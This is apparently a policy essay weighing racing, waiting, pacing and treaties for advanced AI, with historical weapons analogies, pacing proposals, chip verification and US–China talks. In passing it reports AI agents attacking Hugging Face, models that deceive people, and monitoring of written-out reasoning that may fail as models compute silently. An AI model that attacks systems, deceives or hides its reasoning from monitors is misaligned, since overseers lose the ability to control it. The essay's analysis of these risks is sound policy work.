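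The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

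If Nixon had promised to resume building biological weapons once the Soviet Union did, the policy would have failed, because his successors would have learned of the Soviet program about fifteen years too late. But he had decided not to build them at all. That decision depended less on detecting Soviet weapons than on having a substitute for American ones, which nuclear weapons provided. Nobody has identified a Soviet threat or attack that American biological weapons would have prevented.

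The United States did lose some safety, because it ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972 without knowing that its rival was preparing to use smallpox in a war. But protection from smallpox would have come from better intelligence and more vaccine, both of which Nixon's decision allowed, and not from a stock of American anthrax.

### Can a late starter catch up in AI?

More recently, some AI companies have caught up with the leaders quickly. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, and Zhipu claimed to have matched Mythos about as quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 model was close to the best in the world. xAI had the money to put 100,000 advanced chips in a single data centre, and it hired experienced researchers from its rivals. But money does not guarantee success. Meta also had huge numbers of chips, and many developers found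 its Llama 4 models disappointing when they appeared in April 2025.

These companies could learn from published research and other companies' models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without American leaders, which suggests how much this helps.

The Soviet Union had similar help with its first atomic bomb. An officer who joined the Soviet atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them secret American documents, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, used American material to check his own team's results. Even so, the Soviet Union tested its bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test, York notes.

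Following the leader is therefore fairly cheap as long as the leader publishes its research or sells access to its models, and the follower has enough chips. But a state that stopped work for three years might not be able to catch up, because its best engineers would probably have gone abroad and its chips would be out of date. Following would also become much harder if the leader kept its best models to itself, as it might if they were important enough to fight over.

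### From weapons to AI

Commercial value is the most obvious difference between AI and the weapons. The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable uses outside war, so giving it up would have cost the American economy nothing. Giving up advanced AI would mean giving up new medicines, software and profits, and companies would lobby hard against it. But commercial value also makes it cheaper to keep engineers and data centres in reserve. A country that uses ordinary AI in its hospitals and offices already pays for them, and it could turn many of them to advanced AI if a rival began to build it.

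AI also changes faster than bombs did. In York's argument, the United States had 33 months to catch up. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival's models could complete tasks about 300 times as long by the end of that period as at the start. The rival's power would grow more slowly than task length, but a reserve that takes years to become useful would be a poor defence if a rival could use advanced AI to do serious harm within months.

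A rival's progress is harder to detect with AI than it was with hydrogen bombs, though perhaps easier than with germ weapons. A large bomb test scattered radioactive debris around the world, while a germ weapons plant could pass for a vaccine factory. Satellites can show a big data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a dangerous model. Companies usually announce their models to sell them, but a secret government project would have no reason to. AI's abilities also grow gradually, with no clear equivalent of the first test explosion, so officials could spend months arguing about whether the rival had crossed the line that was supposed to end their waiting.

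In both weapons cases, the United States had nuclear weapons to protect it while it went without something else. Those weapons would still protect it from invasion by a country with advanced AI, but they would be much less useful against hackers who broke into its banks, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a bank. A state that waits therefore needs strong computer security, which may require fairly recent AI. So following its rivals looks safer than not building at all, especially for a country with no nuclear weapons of its own and no ally to protect it.

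### Illness and death during a delay

Waiting to build advanced AI could lead to more deaths even if no state had rivals. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient whose condition will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

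In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would be worthwhile only if *x* were below 33%.

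This calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but governments are more likely to face a choice between launching now and launching a little later. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and a year of safety research would reduce it. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives. If so, waiting a year would lengthen lives on average only if it reduced the risk to below about 18%.

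But only about 1 in 130 people die each year (170,000 a day), far fewer than 1 in 40, because most people are not old. At that rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 20% to about 19.5%. Bostrom's model therefore considerably overstates the harm of short delays. Even the lower figure applies only if superintelligence would stop nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, but doctors would first have to test its treatments and get them to billions of people.

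In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because researchers could make it safer much faster once they had the real system to study. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. His position is weak support for a race, since a state that feared being overtaken would find it very hard to pause.

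In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The surgery comparison also leaves out the disagreement among the patients, because whoever launches superintelligence operates on everyone at once. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

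The main reply to the humanitarian argument is that a lasting catastrophe would be far worse than a delay. The deaths from a delay stop when the cures arrive, but extinction would also prevent every future generation from living. If people would otherwise continue to be born at today's rate, about 130 million a year, for another 10,000 years, then reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 13 billion future lives on average. That is more people than would die during two centuries of delay if deaths continued at today's rate.

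Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing will reject this sum. Bostrom leaves such people out of his analysis, but he accepts that very long delays could be best in theory if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to analyse that view too, and that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors.

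Even someone who cares mostly about future generations can have reason to worry about a long delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce other threats to human survival, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose those threats pose a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them. Another year of waiting then makes extinction less likely only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That seems achievable while researchers are still learning quickly how to control AI, but harder once their progress has slowed.

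The humanitarian argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will build advanced AI anyway. If a rival would build it six months later, waiting would probably delay cures by about six months, unless the rival refused to share them. So an advocate of racing can't claim both that a rival is certain to build advanced AI soon and that patients will go without cures for as long as our state waits. A state that waits can also keep using specialised AI to search for drugs without building a superintelligence.

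### Choosing a convenient example

People who want to wait can cite York's account of the hydrogen bomb or the German bomb that never existed, and people who want to race can cite Biopreparat. A single case is not enough to judge a policy of waiting, because each depended on conditions that may be missing from the next. Fermi and Rabi's plan would have been useless if countries could have developed hydrogen bombs without testing them. Nixon's renunciation would have been much riskier if he had given up nuclear weapons as well.

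People who make this mistake often say that Biopreparat proves restraint doesn't work, but can't name anything the Soviet Union gained from the program. Or they say that the hydrogen bomb proves waiting is safe, without mentioning the 2,000 other nuclear weapons. They seldom estimate how long their own state would take to notice a rival's project and catch up.

The outcome of a single case can also depend on luck. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the deaths at Sverdlovsk stopped within weeks. If the plant had leaked smallpox, the disease might have spread around the world, and people would probably now remember Nixon's decision as a warning against trusting the Soviet Union.

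## Can a state slow down while it is ahead?

A state with a lead in AI can use part of that lead to make its systems safer and still stay in front. Amodei calls this pacing, and it is a middle course between racing and waiting.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take long enough over each model to align it and add safeguards, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

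A delay has to be long enough for safety work to catch up but shorter than the lead over China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

The United States may not be able to delay long enough to make AI much safer and still stay ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. But in November he put the American lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If China does not slow down too, a one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead and leave the two countries level.

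### The proposed measures

In September Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so he wants the US government to grant them an exemption, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He compares an international speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is barely possible.

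In his November essay, Amodei outlined an American law for developers at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. It has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks before each frontier training run, and independent auditors would check their reports.
- A government agency or licensed testers would test new models and could block their release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about as much access as employees have.
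- For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new frontier model to help build more capable successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set thresholds of capability and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. Without it, a model can start writing code and running experiments for its successor the day it is finished, and the successor can do the same for the next model. The wait gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

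Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and not pass one until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor a model reliably. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

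OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so better models have lower scores. But developers can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous progress. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that when the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first suggested such limits on 22 November, he did not say what the first one should be or when it should apply.

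A state with a short lead would take different risks with these two kinds of limit. A 90-day wait delays each model by at most 90 days, but it can end before anyone has made the model safe. A threshold holds until the safeguards work, which could take a week or three years, and a rival could take the lead in the meantime.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if its safety work is not far enough along by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted its own waiting period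 of only 14 days. It says the delay helped it move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and has since complained that this put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Brockman says the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before a major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, explaining why the run should be safe.

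Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though it gave only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.2. These releases are consistent with pacing as Amodei defined it, but they make the slowdown hard for outsiders to see.

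Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. The company did disclose a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day wait is harder to verify because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

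Evaluators working inside AI companies could check such things. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

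Infobae complained in September that the only step Anthropic had promised to take on its own was to let other people observe. The complaint is partly out of date, because by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

### How much of the lead a delay uses

The table shows the share of the American lead that each delay would use up if every American developer observed it, Chinese developers did not slow down, and nobody made up any of the lost time. The middle column uses the eight-month gap that CAISI measured in April.

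| Delay | 6-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 23% | 17% | 12% |
| 60 days | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| 90 days | 49% | 37% | 25% |

A state with even the shortest of these leads could delay a model by six weeks and stay ahead. A 90-day delay might use up that lead, especially if it applied to two new models a year.

But the figures for the waiting period are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 72 days with the new one, so they lose 18 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, they lose 60 days. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while AI adds little to AI research, but a long one when self-improvement is fast enough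 to be dangerous.

According to Profile.ru, Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues at Anthropic and will recover some of the six lost weeks, though far from all of them. Chinese companies would also find it harder to close the gap if they had fewer new American models to copy.

The United States has not really made the choice in the table, because only some of its companies have slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If Google is about level with Anthropic, Anthropic's delay barely reduces the US lead, but it also gives the world very little extra time, because Google will release the same capabilities on schedule. A state that wants to slow down has to bind all its leading developers to do so.

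### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety rules aren't meant to slow AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. SB 53 makes the biggest developers publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents.

Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks puts it one to two years ahead. He also assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, because good methods spread quickly between the two countries. He estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about $25 million, or 0.1% of the at least $25 billion needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him to expect ten times as much once he counted complexity, staff and delay. He therefore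 estimates that current rules add 1% to the cost of training, and that future ones, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. With both, an American model that could have been ten times as big as China's best would be about 9.8 times as big.

That reduction shortens the lead by three to six *days*, according to his own conversion from computing power to time. If the rules added 10% to the cost of training, they would shorten the lead by between two weeks and a month.

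This is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would mean losing the race. It applies much less to Amodei's waiting period, since a company that can pay for more testing still cannot recover a month in which it was not allowed to use its best model. Alexander's lead of one to two years is also longer than Amodei's.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Trump rejected the September proposal because he thinks whoever wins AI wins. Even if he is right, a state can slow down without losing as long as it stays ahead. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

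The American lead may be shorter than it appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, Freedom Bunker reports. Astra had come out two months earlier, so on that measure a 90-day wait would use up the whole lead. One index is weak evidence compared with CAISI's broader tests, and American companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, a government should be fairly sure it has an eight-month lead before it plans to use four months of it.

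A state that is ahead could decide, before slowing down, how many months of its lead it must keep. It would then measure the gap regularly and speed up again if the gap fell below that minimum. Officials who say that the United States cannot spare six weeks should be able to say how large a lead would be enough. If they think no lead would be enough, they object to any delay, whatever its length.

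A government can also prepare to slow down before deciding whether to do so. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, recommends steps that would do little harm if fears about self-improving AI are exaggerated. Fist and Khan take seriously an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies, which asked the government to support work on the tools needed for deliberate pacing. Democrats won sweeping victories in November's midterm elections, so the next Congress may be more willing than Trump to consider such measures.

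### Rules written by the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with Amodei's rules, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. In June, David Sacks accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to protect people from the company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

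It is consistent to ask for a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone. A fishing company can sincerely want a quota and still fish until there is one. Amodei's rules also don't obviously favour the leaders. They apply only near the frontier, so a smaller company could catch up while the leaders waited. Le Pogam's complaint has force once that company gets close, because it would then face the same costs with less money to pay them. Public funding for testing would help with those costs.

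Anthropic's lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. In October, a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, and let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed. The next bill the company supports will show whether it prefers this approach or the one in the draft.

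In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to voluntary pacing and a reason to pass a law. Amodei also says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

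### Containment and chip controls

Chinese critics call pacing an attempt to contain China. According to Alberto, Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of AI governance.

Amodei's proposed law would restrain only American companies, so the charge is unfair in that respect. But he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against the theft and distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

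These controls affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that selling China good American chips would cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Alexander converts that into a loss of roughly 8 to 17 months of lead. A Chinese official could fairly point out that Amodei is trying to hold China back by a year while asking Americans to give up a few months.

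So the chip controls that give America room to be cautious may also convince China that it is in a race. In the simplest racing models, a longer lead allows more safety only if the rival's fear of losing doesn't grow faster than the lead. The controls did speed up China's existing drive to make its own chips, but Alexander thinks China will need about a decade to catch up. The controls therefore probably gain America more time than they lose it over the next two or three years, the period that worries Amodei. They look less attractive if the dangerous period will last 15 years.

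Some people would sell chips to China to keep the lead over China small, so that China does not panic. Alexander replies that they cannot then oppose safety rules because the rules would shrink that lead.

A government could reduce the tension by choosing its controls carefully. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder and help each country check whether the other was keeping an agreement. The government could also tell China the conditions under which it would relax the controls. If there are none, China has good reason to think the government is using caution as an excuse to seek dominance.

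### Is slowing down enough?

Supporters of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want governments to prohibit superintelligence, not just slow progress toward it. Lifland is closer to Amodei, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. If talks fail, his fallback is slow development, which is a form of pacing.

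They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If it takes six months, the United States could slow down for that long without losing its lead. Two years would require a longer lead or some Chinese restraint, and ten years would require an agreement.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If he would, China is his main reason for continuing to build AI. If he would not, he has to defend continuing by citing AI's benefits and his confidence that developers can make it safe.

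### Bought time

People who favour pacing often say that a delay "buys time" without saying what safety work will fill it. Amodei raised this problem himself, and he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He wants developers to use a delay to run their operations better, test models more thoroughly, improve alignment, and study the inner workings of models, which they barely understand.

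A delay needs a more definite goal than a general subject for research. Suppose researchers need five months to finish a test that reveals whether a model is hiding its aims, and their company plans to start training a model that needs this test in four months. A six-week delay would be very valuable because the test would be ready in time. If the test would take two years to finish, a six-week delay would achieve almost nothing. If it would take three months, the company could keep to its schedule.

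Anthropic has done best on security, where it can count the problems it has fixed, though the figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. It has not said what alignment result would allow pretraining to begin in January. If a company or government announces how long a delay will last but not what would end it, or cannot say who will do the work, the delay may only postpone the same actions by six weeks.

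## Can rivals agree on limits, or force them on each other?

The country in the lead can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. If learning to control superintelligence takes longer than that, the United States will have to persuade or force China to slow down too.

An agreement needs a limit, a way to check that both sides keep to it, and a response that deters cheating. The treaty on medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 had all three. Both governments promised to scrap every land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited missile bases, and for 13 years a team from each country watched the gates of a missile factory in the other. If one side cheated, the other could leave, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The Biological Weapons Convention had no routine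 inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for years before anyone could prove it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary pause in AI development to fail for much the same reason. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. If neither side could check on the other, each would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

Checks don't have to be perfect. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze thought a treaty was verifiable enough if the United States could detect any important violation in time to respond effectively. Suppose a secret AI project would take three years and inspectors had a 30% chance of finding it each year. They would have a 66% chance of finding it before it finished. That might deter a government that would lose its supply of chips if caught, but not one that expected to dominate the world if it went undetected. In a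 trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to, even imperfect checks could give each side much of the confidence it lacks.

### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check, because developers need many of them and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would register each chip and its buyer, officials would visit data centres to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that they were still there. Chips could also report their location, which a government could check by timing signals to and from them. Satellites can find large undeclared data centres.

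A rough calculation shows how big a project has to be before inspectors are likely to notice it. A bill now before Congress would cover AI systems that take at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 10²⁵ calculations would keep one chip busy for about 290,000 days. More chips would finish sooner but use more power:

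| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ calculations | Approximate power use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips needs its own large power supply and would be hard to hide. A thousand chips fit into about thirty racks in an ordinary warehouse, but a model that takes 290 days to train there may be out of date when it is finished.

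Algorithms are much harder to check, because they consist of ideas and computer code. If better algorithms halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the thousand chips in the warehouse could produce in about five weeks what once took them 290 days. A limit on calculations therefore has to fall over time, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

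Limits also encourage states to build just below them. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to restrict battleships, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. They also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, then built dozens as close to the cap as they could.

Counting chips in China is hard partly because Chinese companies now make a large share of the chips their country uses for AI, and tracking features in American chips would miss these. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November, according to AsiaOne. Even an inspector inside a data centre might not know whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

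Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether they break the rules. Neither side would then have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI.

Governments can still agree on limits they can check and leave out the rest. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. A first AI treaty might similarly cover only the largest data centres.

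### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held AI talks in September during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI talks candid, in-depth and constructive, a description that gives very little information about them.

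When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The next night the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

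The American account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November comes mainly from a television interview with Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These rules differ because a drone that picks out a truck and destroys it has made a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major operation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

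China's foreign ministry said the US and China should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems. The ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation, but it did not describe how this would work, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding to keep military AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

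The day after he rejected global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no content, date or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump objects only to rules that other countries would help to write, but he has not said so.

The two governments are therefore talking and have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has accepted a published limit on what it may build. The table compares their arrangements with the two older treaties.

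| Arrangement | Limit | Check | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors at bases and factories | Leave the treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No routine inspections | Complain to the UN Security Council |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | None | None | None |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | A human involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | None published | None published |
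| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Not yet stated | Not yet stated | Not yet stated |

Talks between Washington and Beijing limit AI only if they oblige a government to refrain from something. The usual mistake is to count the meetings themselves as evidence that the two are "getting AI under control," without being able to name any such obligation. American companies were as free to train larger models during the week of the Shenzhen summit as they had been the week before. People who make this mistake may then oppose slowing down at home because they think diplomats are dealing with the problem.

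Dialogue can still be valuable. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety give the United States useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. A warning channel could also prevent an accidental war. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the Chinese government might have blamed the American government, and a prompt, credible explanation would have mattered a great deal.

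### Proposals for a ban

Campaigners and some politicians want limits much stricter than anything Trump and Xi have discussed. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Press reports listed in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* name Prince Harry, Meghan and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. A ban that can end is easier to support, but the statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agreed. A government could therefore end the ban early by appointing a sympathetic panel, or prolong it indefinitely by waiting for unanimity.

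"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of American AI companies in July 2026, asks only for government support for the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. A government could provide that support without deciding whether to slow down. Starting early would be sensible, because a president who needed an agreement quickly could not sign one if nobody knew how to verify compliance.

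The most detailed proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and Representative Greg Casar introduced the next day as H.R. 10538. According to The Standard, the House bill would work as follows:

- A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee advanced AI, which generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The department's head would adjust this threshold every year.
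- Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy ones not yet released.
- Nobody could develop artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

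Unlike the Statement, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The threshold for the pause is low by current standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice as many calculations to train as the threshold, so the pause would cover practically every new leading model. It might also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the final law made an exception.

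The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined superintelligence in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, which would ban most of what people call AGI. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, which is closer to the wording of the House bill. Even that is broader than researchers' usual definition. A system slightly better than people in 60% of fields and useless in the rest would qualify, and courts would have to decide whether "human" meant an average person or the best expert in each field.

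Both bills are still in committee, and if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. But Trump could veto either one, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### Would a ban make sense if China refused?

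Many people who would like AI to slow down think a ban in one country would be useless or harmful. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also stop, and that Amodei has said something similar about slowing down. On this view, if the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would face the same dangers a little later, with less influence over how anyone handled them. Fully staffing a new department could easily take more than a year, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead.

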